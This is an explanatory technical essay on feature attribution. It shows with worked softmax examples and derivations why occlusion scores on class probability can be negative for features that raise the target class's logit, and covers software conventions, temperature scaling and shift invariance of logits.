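# Why occlusion-style attribution can give negative scores to features that actually support the predicted class

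## Logits, softmax and what an occlusion score measures

Occlusion is a method for explaining a classifier's output for a particular input. Someone covers part of an image, or replaces a word in a text, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. People usually infer that the missing part supported the model's answer if the model becomes less confident in it, and that the part counted against the answer if the model becomes more confident. Occlusion is a type of feature attribution, which gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. The Alan Turing Institute's *Occlusion Sensitivity* lists pneumonia detection among its uses, where someone covers areas of a chest X-ray with grey patches, one at a time, to see which ones lower the model's confidence.

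A model can be more confident in its answer when a region is hidden, even if that region supported the answer. The region can raise the raw score for the predicted class and still get a negative occlusion score, because people often measure the class's probability, which also depends on the raw scores of all the other classes.

### From logits to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. The last layer of the network produces one raw number for each class, the logit, which can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

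p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C)]

Here z_c is the logit of class c, p_c is its probability and C is the number of classes. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

A hypothetical model has three classes, leopard, jaguar and sofa. Given a photograph of a leopard with a visible patch of spotted fur, it produces logits of 3 for leopard, 2 for jaguar and 0 for sofa. The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47, so softmax gives leopard a probability of 20.09 / 28.47 = 0.705, jaguar 0.259 and sofa 0.035. The model predicts leopard, so leopard is the target class, the one whose score we want to explain. Jaguar and sofa are rival classes, and 0.705 is the model's confidence.

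The denominator of leopard's probability depends on jaguar's logit. Lowering that logit from 2 to 1 would raise confidence in leopard to 0.844, even if leopard's logit and all the others stayed the same.

### Covering the patch and running the model again

The procedure is short. Record the output for the intact input, replace one patch or word, run the model again, and subtract the second output from the first. The result is the occlusion score:

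occlusion score = output with the feature present − output with the feature removed

The output here is confidence unless stated otherwise. A score is positive if removing the feature lowered confidence and negative if removing it raised confidence.

Occlusion replaces a feature rather than strictly removing it. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that machine-learning models do not process incomplete inputs, so a replacement value has to fill the feature's place. This value may be a constant, such as grey or zero, or a substitute drawn from some distribution. Every occlusion score is relative to this choice, and a bad choice alone can produce a misleading score.

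Now suppose covering the spotted fur gives logits of 2.5 for leopard, 0.5 for jaguar and 0 for sofa. The exponentials are 12.18, 1.65 and 1, their sum is 14.83, and confidence in leopard is 12.18 / 14.83 = 0.821.

| Class | Logit with patch | Logit without | Logit effect | Probability with patch | Probability without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard (target) | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0.705 | 0.821 | −0.116 |
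| Jaguar | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 0.259 | 0.111 | +0.148 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.067 | −0.032 |

The fourth column shows each class's logit effect, written ξ with the class as subscript. This is the class's logit with the feature present minus its logit with the feature removed. For leopard it is +0.5, so the fur raised leopard's logit. But the occlusion score is −0.116, so a heat map would colour the fur as evidence against leopard.

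Covering the fur cut leopard's exponential by about 39%, from 20.09 to 12.18, and the sum of the exponentials by about 48%, from 28.47 to 14.83. The sum fell by a larger proportion because it includes jaguar's exponential, which fell by about 78%, from 7.39 to 1.65. Leopard's share of the sum therefore rose. Jaguars have spotted fur too, and in this model the fur raised jaguar's logit more than leopard's.

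A sign flip occurs when a feature raises the target's logit but gets a negative occlusion score on confidence. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. They attribute sign flips to features that the target shares with another class, and note that such sharing is common because classes often have low-level concepts in common. Whether a shared feature's score flips depends on how much the feature changes the rival classes' logits and how much weight those classes have in the softmax.

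### Where the method came from

In the original occlusion experiment, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or relying on the surrounding context. They slid a grey square across a picture and plotted the model's probability for the correct class at each position, without subtracting it from the probability for the uncovered picture. Low values therefore marked the places that mattered. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply.

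They also plotted the most probable class at each position of the occluder, which shows the competition between classes. When the dog's face was covered but a ball was still in view, the model's prediction switched to "tennis ball". Their second picture, of a car, shows that the result depends heavily on which quantity is measured. The strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

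Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the subtraction explicit in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. As a benchmark for faster methods, they used a version of occlusion they named Occlusion-1. It sets one input feature at a time to zero and subtracts the new target output from the original. This order of subtraction determines what the sign means, and they give the usual colour code of red for features that contribute positively to the target output and blue for features that suppress it.

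Many other parts of the procedure can be changed. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records that Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixel values in 2014. Ancona and colleagues covered the same image with grey patches of several sizes and got visibly different maps, which focused on the main subject only when the patches were large. They attribute this to the network's nonlinearity, which means that the effect of covering a large area is not the sum of the effects of covering its parts. The method is also slow because every patch requires another run of the model, and they cite a case in which one image took hours.

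### Signs and outputs in software

Before interpreting a negative value on an occlusion map, it helps to know what the software computed, because packages differ in their sign convention and in the output they measure.

MathWorks' reference page *occlusionSensitivity* describes a MATLAB function of the same name that follows the convention above. The function subtracts the occluded output from the original, so higher positive values mark regions that contribute positively to the chosen class. For classification, users are meant to choose the class's channel in the softmax layer, which makes the output a confidence. By default, the function replaces occluded pixels with the mean of each colour channel. In one example, MathWorks interprets the areas shown in red on a dog photograph as evidence for "miniature poodle" because covering them lowers the score. With the running example's logits,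 the function would return −0.116 for the spotted fur.

The documentation for MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, is more confusing. MONAI's *Visualizations* (version 1.5.0) describes a map of the class probabilities that the model gives after the covering, much like the original maps of Zeiler and Fergus, and not a map of differences. The same page states that "more negative values imply the corresponding occluded volume was more important". Since a probability cannot fall below zero, "more negative" can only mean "lower". For the fur, the map would show 0.821, and a user would need the uncovered confidence of 0.705 to see that this is a rise. Someone who applied MONAI's rule to a difference score of −0.116 would conclude that the fur was important evidence for leopard, the opposite of what the score means under the MathWorks convention.

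MONAI 0.4.0 subtracted the covered probability from the uncovered one, so higher values meant more important regions. Version 0.5.0 dropped the subtraction and introduced the "more negative" sentence. MONAI (2026) released version 1.6.0 on June 11, so anyone who relies on these maps should check the documentation for their installed release.

MONAI versions before 1.5.0 choose between softmax and sigmoid by counting the channels of the input image. A greyscale scan has one channel, so by default it gets the sigmoid even when the model has several classes. The sigmoid maps each logit to a value between 0 and 1 without using the other classes' logits. For leopard it would give 0.953 with the fur and 0.924 without it, so the sign flip that softmax produces from the same logits would disappear.

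Captum, a library for explaining PyTorch models, computes occlusion scores from the output of a function the user supplies. It replaces each rectangular window of the input with a baseline, zero by default, and takes the difference in that output. Where windows overlap, it averages the differences, so a pixel with a negative score may have been part of some windows whose removal lowered the output.

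Captum's tutorial *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions* shows how easy it is to lose track of which output is being explained. A ResNet18 image classifier labels a photograph of three bottles and two TV monitors "wine bottle" with a confidence of 0.125. That confidence is computed with softmax, but the attribution uses the model's logits. The map gives the monitors a slightly negative score for "wine bottle", which means their presence lowered the wine-bottle logit. The leopard's fur, by contrast, raised its class's logit, though the two would look alike on a heat map. DEEL's Xplique library also defines occlusion as the original class score minus the occluded one, using scores before softmax.

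### Three things "supports the class" can mean

In one sense, the spotted fur supports leopard because it raises leopard's logit by 0.5. The Captum tutorial measures support this way. The measure is appealing because it involves only leopard's logit, so the fur's effect on jaguar doesn't change the result.

The question could instead be about leopard's probability, which the fur lowers by 0.116. The MathWorks function measures this change when users follow the instructions for classification. Probability is also the number people tend to act on. If a wildlife survey accepted only identifications above 0.8, it would reject the intact photograph, at 0.705, and accept the one with the fur covered, at 0.821.

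"Support" can also be comparative, meaning that a feature favors leopard over a particular alternative. The pairwise contrast measures this by subtracting the feature's effect on the rival's logit from its effect on the target's logit. Against jaguar, the contrast is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and leopard is 2.7 times as probable as jaguar with the fur visible but 7.4 times as probable without it. Against sofa, the contrast is 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, and the ratio falls from 20.1 with the fur to 12.2 without it. The fur therefore helps distinguish a leopard from a sofa but makes it harder to distinguish one from a jaguar, roughly as a person would expect given that both cats have spots.

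All these answers come from the same two runs of the model, and we could not settle which of them to call "support" by running it a third time.

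## Working out when the sign flips

The score was negative because covering the fur shrank leopard's exponential by a smaller proportion than it shrank the sum of the exponentials. The same comparison gives an exact test for any feature and any number of classes. Cai and colleagues use this test to define a weak positive contributor, and they prove in an appendix that such a feature always gets a negative score on confidence. The consequences below and the numerical examples with invented logits are calculated from their inequality and are not results from their paper.

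### From a negative score to a condition on the rivals

Let z_c be the logit of class c with the feature removed. With the feature present the logit is z_c + ξ_c, by the definition of the logit effect. The letter t stands for the target, r for a rival, and k for any class, including the target. The occlusion score on confidence is negative when

exp(z_t + ξ_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k + ξ_k) < exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

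The left side is confidence with the feature and the right side is confidence without it. Since exp(z_t + ξ_t) equals exp(z_t) × exp(ξ_t), we can divide both sides by exp(z_t) and then multiply both by the denominator on the left:

exp(ξ_t) < Σ_k exp(z_k + ξ_k) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

This is already a usable test. The left side is the factor by which the feature multiplies the target's exponential, and the right side is the factor by which it multiplies the sum. For the fur these are 1.65 and 28.47 / 14.83 = 1.92. But the target's logit is still part of both sums on the right, which hides how little it matters. To get rid of it, multiply through by Σ_k exp(z_k) and write the target's term separately from the rivals':

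exp(ξ_t) exp(z_t) + exp(ξ_t) Σ_r exp(z_r) < exp(z_t + ξ_t) + Σ_r exp(z_r + ξ_r)

The first term on each side is the same number, so the two cancel. Dividing what remains by Σ_r exp(z_r) gives

exp(ξ_t) < Σ_r w_r exp(ξ_r), where w_r = exp(z_r) / [sum of exp(z) over all rivals]

The right side is a weighted average of the rivals' exponentiated logit effects. Each rival's weight w_r is its share of the non-target probability when the feature is removed, p_r / (1 − p_t).

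Cai and colleagues' theorem is that this inequality implies a negative score, but their proof starts from a negative score and derives the inequality. The proof still holds because every step can be reversed, since each one multiplies or divides by a positive number or cancels equal terms. The score is therefore negative exactly when the inequality holds.

The definition of a weak positive contributor also requires exp(ξ_t) to be greater than 1, meaning that the feature raises the target's logit. "Weak" is relative to the feature's effect on other classes, so a feature that raised the target's logit by 5 would still be a weak contributor if it raised the main rivals' logits by 6.

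In the running example the rivals are jaguar and sofa:

| Rival | Probability without patch | Weight | Logit effect | exp(logit effect) | Weight × exp(logit effect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 0.111 | 0.622 | +1.5 | 4.48 | 2.79 |
| Sofa | 0.067 | 0.378 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |

The last column adds up to 3.17, but the fur multiplies leopard's exponential by only 1.65, so the score is negative. With the same rivals, leopard's logit effect would have to be above ln 3.17 = 1.15 for the score to be positive.

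The weights have to come from the run with the feature removed. It is easy to use the probabilities for the intact photograph by mistake, because those are usually at hand. With the fur visible, jaguar's share of the non-leopard probability is 0.88, and these weights would give an average of 4.07 and a threshold of 1.40. A patch with the same effects on the rivals and a leopard effect of 1.3 would then appear to have a negative score when its score is positive.

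The opposite mismatch is also possible, because the inequality does not require ξ_t to be positive. If adding another patch changed the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (2.5, 0.5, 0), it would lower leopard's logit by 0.5 but get an occlusion score of +0.116.

To focus on the sign, Cai and colleagues assume that a "perfect absence state" is available, so that the logit with the feature equals the logit without it plus the feature's true contribution. The algebra does not need this assumption, because ξ can be the measured difference between two runs. The inequality then gives the correct sign for that pair of runs, whatever the replacement value. Cai and colleagues also stress that the definition concerns true contributions and so does not depend on any explanation method. A better attribution method would therefore not remove the flip.

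### The same test in log-odds

Log-odds make the result easier to use. The log-odds of the target are ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)). Under softmax, p_t / (1 − p_t) is the target's exponential divided by the sum of the rivals' exponentials, so the log-odds are z_t − ln Σ_r exp(z_r). Subtracting the value without the feature from the value with it gives

change in log-odds = ξ_t − ln Σ_r w_r exp(ξ_r)

For the fur this is 0.5 − 1.153 = −0.653. Calculating the log-odds directly gives the same difference, with 0.873 with the fur and 1.526 without it. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so the change in log-odds always has the same sign as the occlusion score on confidence.

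The target's own logit z_t does not appear on the right-hand side, so the model's confidence in the target affects the size of the occlusion score but not its sign. The table changes only leopard's starting logit and keeps all the logit effects and both rivals' logits from the running example.

| Leopard's logit with / without patch | Confidence with / without patch | Occlusion score | Change in log-odds |
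|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 / 1.6 | 0.493 / 0.652 | −0.158 | −0.653 |
| 3 / 2.5 | 0.705 / 0.821 | −0.116 | −0.653 |
| 7 / 6.5 | 0.992 / 0.996 | −0.004 | −0.653 |

In the last row, the fur would barely show on a heat map of confidence, although it shifts the odds against leopard by the same factor as in the other two rows. A negative region on a very confident prediction may be faint only because a given shift in odds changes a probability near 1 very little.

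### Which classes must gain and which must lose

The second line of the derivation applies to every class, not only the target. A feature raises a class's probability if it multiplies that class's exponential by more than it multiplies the sum. In the running example, the feature multiplies the sum by 1.92 and the exponentials for jaguar, leopard and sofa by 4.48, 1.65 and 1, so only jaguar gains probability.

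The factor for the sum is an average of the factors for the classes, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. The class with the largest logit effect therefore gains probability and the class with the smallest loses it, unless the feature changes every logit by the same amount, in which case no probabilities change. The target's sign can flip only if the feature raises at least one rival's logit by more than it raises the target's.

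Researchers in educational testing have applied this. Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, use a softmax to model which option a student picks on a multiple-choice question, with logits that depend on the student's ability. To ensure that the probability of the correct answer rises with ability everywhere, they build the correct option's logit from the sum of the rising functions for all the options, so that it rises at least as fast as every incorrect option's logit. A weaker condition would be enough at any given level of ability, since the correct option's logit only has to rise faster than the probability-weighted average across the options. But that average changes with the probabilities, and comparing the correct option with the fastest-rising incorrect one avoids having to calculate it.

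The sign of the target's score can flip even when the feature barely affects most rivals. Every term in the weighted average is positive, so one rival is enough if w_r exp(ξ_r) alone is greater than exp(ξ_t). In logits, the effect on that rival must exceed the effect on the target by more than ln(1/w_r). Jaguar's weight is 0.622, so the effect on jaguar must exceed the effect on leopard by more than 0.47, and it does so by 1. For a rival with only 1% of the non-target probability, the difference would have to be more than 4.6. This is why a feature in a thousand-class model can strongly raise some obscure class without visibly changing the target's score.

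Averaging the rivals' logit effects without exponentiating them first can give the wrong sign. Suppose a target has a logit effect of 1 and two equally weighted rivals have effects of 0 and 1.9. The rivals' mean effect is 0.95, slightly less than the target's, which suggests a positive score. But the average of their exponentials is (1 + 6.69) / 2 = 3.84, which is above exp(1) = 2.72, so the target's log-odds fall by 0.346. If the logits without the feature were (3, 0, 0), adding it would lower confidence from 0.909 to 0.877. Because exponentiating gives extra weight to large effects, the score is always negative when the target's effect is below the weighted mean of its rivals' effects, but it can have either sign when the target's effect is above that mean.

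### One output or two

Some two-class classifiers have a single logit z, which a sigmoid turns into the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The log-odds are then z, and the change in log-odds is ξ. A feature that raises the logit must raise the probability, so occlusion cannot produce a sign flip.

Other two-class models have a logit for each class and apply softmax. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes in passing that confidence is then a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. A feature that raises both logits therefore gets a negative score if it raises the other class's logit more. If the running example had no sofa class, confidence in leopard would be 0.731 with the fur and 0.881 without it, a score of −0.150, even though the fur still raises leopard's logit by 0.5. Anyone explaining a two-class model should check which design it has before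 assuming that a positive logit effect guarantees a positive score.

### The same reversal in employment data

Statisticians know the problem from multinomial logit, a regression model that applies softmax to logits that are linear in the predictors. Rodríguez's *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients* uses 1987 data on 1,717 young men who were in school, at work, or at home doing neither. School is the baseline, so its logit is fixed at 0. The coefficient for being Black is +0.311 in the equation for work and +0.813 in the equation for home. Rodríguez calls it a common mistake to conclude from the +0.311 that Black men in the sample were more likely to be working. Holding education and experience fixed, the model's average predicted probability of working is 0.7275 for Black men and 0.7710 for the others, a difference of −0.043.

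Exponentiating the coefficients in the inequality gives 1.365 for work, 2.255 for home and 1 for school. The predicted probability of working falls if 1.365 is less than the weighted average of 2.255 and 1, which happens when home accounts for more than 29% of the non-work probability. In the averages that Rodríguez reports with the indicator set to non-Black, home accounts for about 72%. This share varies from man to man with education and experience, and so does the sign of the effect. Rodríguez's derivative-based estimates range from −0.125 to +0.059 across the sample, with a mean of −0.041. The coefficients are the same for everyone, so the estimates differ only because the weights do.

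The example illustrates the arithmetic well but is weaker evidence about the labour market. The work coefficient has a standard error of 0.28, so the data are compatible with no positive logit effect. The example also compares groups of people rather than two versions of one input.

### Small changes and full removal

Many attribution methods do not remove anything. They use a gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes as someone changes the feature very slightly. Lerma and Lucas, in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of a softmax probability from the gradients of the logits. Raising a class's own logit raises its probability at the rate p_c(1 − p_c), and raising the logit of another class i lowers it at the rate p_c p_i. Adding up the effects that a feature has through all the logits gives

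∂p_c = p_c (∂z_c − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k)

where ∂ stands for the rate of change with respect to the feature. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *ECSEL*, obtain the same expression for a classifier whose logits are explicit equations. They interpret it in terms of competition: a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average effect over all classes.

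That average includes the class itself. If we exclude the class, the formula becomes p_c(1 − p_c) times the difference between ∂z_c and the average over the rivals alone. As with occlusion, the comparison with the rivals determines the sign, and the target's confidence affects only the size. At a confidence of 0.99, the factor p_c(1 − p_c) is about 0.01. This is the vanishing gradient that Lerma and Lucas warn about for confident predictions.

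Unlike the occlusion test, the gradient test averages the rivals' effects without exponentiating them, and it takes the weights from the intact input instead of the covered one.

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, supply a formula that connects the two. They want to explain how words in a prompt change the log-probability of a language model's response, and they mask the words to find out. A gradient at the original prompt is only an approximation to the effect of masking, so they replace the slope at one point with the slope of the line joining the two observed points. For softmax this gives

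change in ln p_t = ξ_t − Σ_k v_k ξ_k

The weights v_k sum to 1 over all classes, including the target. Each is proportional to the logarithmic mean of the class's two probabilities (their difference divided by the difference of their logarithms), which always lies between them. In the running example, the weights are 0.772 for leopard, 0.177 for jaguar and 0.050 for sofa, and the average effect is 0.652. The change in ln p_t is therefore 0.5 − 0.652 = −0.152, which matches ln(0.705 / 0.821).

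As the change shrinks, each class's two probabilities converge, the weights become ordinary probabilities, and the formula becomes the gradient formula. So a weighted average of logit effects describes full removal exactly, provided the weights depend on both runs. However, these weights also depend on the target's probabilities and the size of the change, whereas the weights in Cai and colleagues' inequality depend only on the rivals' logits in the covered run.

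### Fading the feature in

Fading the feature in gradually shows when a gradient and an occlusion score disagree. Let s be the feature's strength, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose that the logit of each class k is linear in s, equal to z_k + sξ_k. Let R(s) be the average of ξ_k over the rival classes, weighted by their shares of the non-target probability at strength s. The log-odds of the target class t then change with s at the rate ξ_t − R(s).

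As s increases, rivals with larger effects take a larger share of the weight, so R(s) never falls. Its rate of change is the weighted variance of the rivals' effects, which cannot be negative. So once ξ_t − R(s) is negative, it stays negative. The target's probability can rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise to a peak and then fall, but it cannot fall and then rise again.

Segado, Adair and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data*, describe curves with a peak for a standard model of multiple-choice answers in which the logits are linear in a student's ability. If one option's slope lies between those of two others, its probability peaks at some intermediate ability and falls on both sides. For instance, a wrong answer can appeal most to students who know a little. They note that such curves are common in real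 test data and that a model with only two outcomes cannot produce them.

Under this assumption there is at most one peak, so the gradient and the occlusion score can disagree in sign only when the gradient is negative and the score is positive. If the gradient at the intact input is positive, the probability has risen all the way from s = 0, so the occlusion score must be positive too. If the gradient is negative, the probability may have fallen throughout, or it may have risen and then fallen only part of the way back, in which case the occlusion score is still positive.

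For the spotted fur, the gradient and the occlusion score are both negative. Along the straight path, the gradient of confidence is −0.064 when the fur is absent and −0.171 when it is fully present. The occlusion score, −0.116, is the average gradient along this path.

In a second invented case, the occlusion score is positive. The logits for leopard, jaguar and sofa are (2.5, −1.5, 0) without a feature and (3, 0, 0) with it. The logit effects are +0.5, +1.5 and 0, the same as for the fur. The only difference is that jaguar starts 2 logits lower, so its weight among the rivals after removal is 0.182 instead of 0.622. The average of the rivals' exponentiated effects is 1.635, a little below leopard's 1.649. The feature therefore raises confidence from 0.9088 to 0.9094, an occlusion score of +0.0007.

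The gradient at the intact input is nevertheless negative, at −0.021. As the feature goes from absent to full strength, confidence rises from 0.909 to a peak of 0.914 at about 54% strength, then drops back almost to where it started. Jaguar is too improbable at first for its rising logit to matter, but by the end it has half of the non-leopard probability. A gradient map would mark the feature as evidence against leopard, and an occlusion map would mark it as very slightly in favour. Both are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change at full strength and occlusion measures the effect of removing the feature entirely.

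It is a strong assumption that the logits change linearly. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so the assumption holds when someone interpolates the inputs to that layer, but it generally fails when someone fades a patch of pixels from grey to fur, because the earlier layers are nonlinear. Confidence could then have several peaks, and a positive gradient at the intact photograph would no longer guarantee a positive score. The inequality for full removal still holds, since it involves only the two endpoints.

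### Dividing the logits by a temperature

The second case is so finely balanced that a routine adjustment changes its sign. Engineers often divide all of a model's logits by a positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) describes the usual procedure of choosing the temperature on held-out data to make the model's probabilities more reliable. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number does not change which logit is largest.

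With a temperature of 2, the second case has logits of (1.25, −0.75, 0) without the feature and (1.5, 0, 0) with it. Confidence is 0.703 without the feature and 0.691 with it, so the score is −0.012, compared with +0.0007 at a temperature of 1. Dividing the logits by 2 halves all the logit effects, but it also brings the rivals' logits closer together and raises jaguar's weight after removal from 0.182 to 0.321. The score turns negative at a temperature of about 1.04 and remains negative at every higher temperature.

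At very low temperatures, the most probable rival has nearly all the weight, so the sign depends on whether the feature widens the gap between the target's logit and the highest rival logit. In the second case, the gap grows from 2.5 to 3, so the score is positive. At very high temperatures, all rivals count almost equally, so the sign depends on whether the feature raises the target's logit by more than it raises the rivals' logits on average. The rivals' average increase is 0.75 here, which is more than the target's, so the score is negative. The spotted fur fails both comparisons, and its score is negative at every temperature. With only two classes, the single rival always has all the weight, so temperature never affects the sign.

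An occlusion score is a model's confidence on the intact input minus its confidence on the covered one, so its sign flips if temperature changes which input has the higher confidence. Researchers have studied whether this can happen in selective classifiers, which decline to answer when their confidence is low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* gives an example with three classes. Logits of (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3) give confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, but 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. The model predicts the first class for both inputs, so if they were the intact and covered versions of one photograph, the occlusion score would go from +0.064 to −0.017.

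*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) has a similar example with four classes, in which three images rank differently by confidence at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3. This is less direct evidence about occlusion, because each image has a different predicted class, while an occlusion score uses the same class before and after occlusion.

According to the selective-classifier paper, such swaps are rare because the two confidence curves cross only at isolated temperatures and only for finely tuned logits. The crossings are isolated, but this is not very reassuring, because the curves in the second case cross at a single temperature and the order stays reversed at all higher temperatures. Occlusion also compares two versions of the same input, which often have nearly equal confidence, so small scores seem especially likely to change sign. These constructed examples cannot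 show how often this happens in trained networks, which would have to be measured.

There is some evidence that recalibration changes explanations in practice, though it concerns the ranking of features, not the signs of their scores. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) tests a recalibration method called ReCalX on tabular data, using Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. On an electricity dataset, removing the three features ranked highest after recalibration increased the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the three ranked highest before it.

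ReCalX complicates the sign test because it can apply different temperatures to the intact and covered inputs. In the version in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, the temperature depends on how heavily the input is perturbed, with a separate value for each of ten levels. Suppose the intact leopard photograph kept a temperature of 1 and the covered one got 1.5. Confidence without the fur would drop from 0.821 to 0.688, below the 0.705 for the intact photograph, and the fur's score would change from −0.116 to +0.017 without any change in the network's logits. The inequality still holds, but its logit effects must be differences between the rescaled logits.

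## Whether a positive logit effect means support

The sign flip in the running example depends on the fur raising leopard's logit by 0.5. A sceptic can object that the model's predictions do not determine this number. A second model could give the same probabilities for every photograph even though its leopard logit falls when the fur is visible. The predictions would then give us no reason to say that the fur supports leopard, and the puzzle would come from an arbitrary choice of logits.

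### Identical probabilities from different logits

The objection is correct about the mathematics. If we add the same number c to every logit, the probability of class t becomes

exp(z_t + c) / Σ_k exp(z_k + c) = exp(c) exp(z_t) / [exp(c) Σ_k exp(z_k)] = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The factor exp(c) cancels, so the probability stays the same. This property is called shift invariance. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, give the same proof and point out that c can depend on the input in any way, as long as it is the same for every class.

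We can therefore use one shift when the fur is visible and another when it is covered. Suppose we lower every logit by 1 only when the fur is visible. The intact photograph's logits go from (3, 2, 0) to (2, 1, −1), with exponentials 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which sum to 10.48. Confidence in leopard is 7.39 / 10.48 = 0.705, as before. The covered photograph keeps its logits of (2.5, 0.5, 0), so the logit effects change from (0.5, 1.5, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5, −1). The occlusion score is still −0.116, but leopard's logit effect is now negative too, so the two no longer differ in sign.

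Conversely, any feature with a negative occlusion score becomes a weak positive contributor if we raise every logit by a large enough amount whenever the feature is present. Cai and colleagues define a weak positive contributor as a feature that raises the target's logit and satisfies an inequality between the target and its rivals. The shift multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same number, so it doesn't affect whether the inequality holds, but it can change whether the feature raises the target's logit.

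Two sets of logits that give the same probabilities can differ only by a constant added to every logit, as *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) states in a corollary. This follows from the ratio of two probabilities, p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j), which makes the gap between their logits ln(p_i / p_j). The probabilities therefore determine only the differences between logits.

The proof applies to the numbers that enter softmax. In some models, these are logits that have already been squashed with a tanh function. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to every logit before this step can change the squashed logits by different amounts. Google's language model Gemma 2 squashes its logits this way, with a default cap of 30. If it had leopard and jaguar logits of 3 and 2, adding 10 to both before the cap would narrow the gap after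 it from 0.99 to 0.84.

### Heat maps that change while the predictions stay the same

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, apply shift invariance to the gradients of logits with respect to pixels. Adding any single function of the input to all the logits adds that function's gradient to every logit gradient, but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. A heat map of one class's logit gradient can therefore take any form without changing how the model classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", although a large share of interpretability research uses them.

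Srinivas and Fleuret's argument also covers occlusion. Researchers often test a heat map by deleting the pixels it ranks highest or lowest and recording how much the output changes. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probabilities or accuracy for this test, rather than the change in logits.

Lerma and Lucas demonstrated the problem by altering VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They then applied Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map by weighting a layer's feature maps according to the gradient of a class score. In the altered network, the map for "soccer ball" highlighted the upper-left corner instead of the ball. The map for "maze" highlighted the same corner, whereas the original network's map had highlighted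 lines drawn on the grass. Maps computed from probabilities were the same in both networks.

This is a proof of concept on a handful of pictures, and it uses gradients rather than occlusion, but the same shift would distort occlusion scores computed on logits. Covering any patch that feeds those top-left units would change every class's logit by the same extra amount, which would not affect the probabilities.

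Further training would not repair the altered network because the loss depends only on the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the added term is zero. Lerma and Lucas warn that an attacker could put such a model in a public repository, where users would have trouble noticing the alteration because all the model's outputs are correct.

Something similar could happen by accident. In their paper comparing scores before and after softmax, Lerma and Lucas consider two features that each add the same amount to every logit, with a larger amount for one feature than for the other. Neither feature changes the probabilities, but a map based on logits would rank one above the other, and a second training run could produce an equally good model with the opposite ranking. They show only that this is possible and don't establish that it happens often.

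*How to Probe* (2025) describes two equivalent probes (simple classifiers trained on the features of an existing network) for the class "bighorn". Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output score backwards through the network, gave different maps for the two probes. The paper suggests shift invariance as the cause, and concludes that when probes are trained with softmax, we cannot expect positive attributions to mark features specific to the class.

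*Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) describes the same problem for class activation maps, which multiply each feature map by the class's weight for it and add up the results. Subtracting a large constant from every weight lowers all the logits by the same amount, so the probabilities do not change. But positive weights become negative, and since many of these methods set negative values to zero, a highlighted region can vanish from the map. Oh and Noh call this sign collapse and avoid it by training a separate set of sigmoid outputs.

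Sign collapse is easy to confuse with a sign flip. In a sign collapse, rewriting the model changes the sign of a feature's contribution to a logit but leaves every probability the same. A sign flip happens without any change to the model, when a feature raises the target's logit but lowers its probability.

### The zero point that training sets

Many equivalent versions of a model are possible, but nobody adds arbitrary functions to a network's logits in ordinary training. Training may reliably produce one particular version, and a logit effect in that version could then have a definite meaning.

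Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the model's probability for class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the y values, so the derivatives add up to 0. For the intact leopard photograph, the derivatives are −0.295 for leopard, +0.259 for jaguar and +0.035 for sofa, which add up to 0 apart from rounding.

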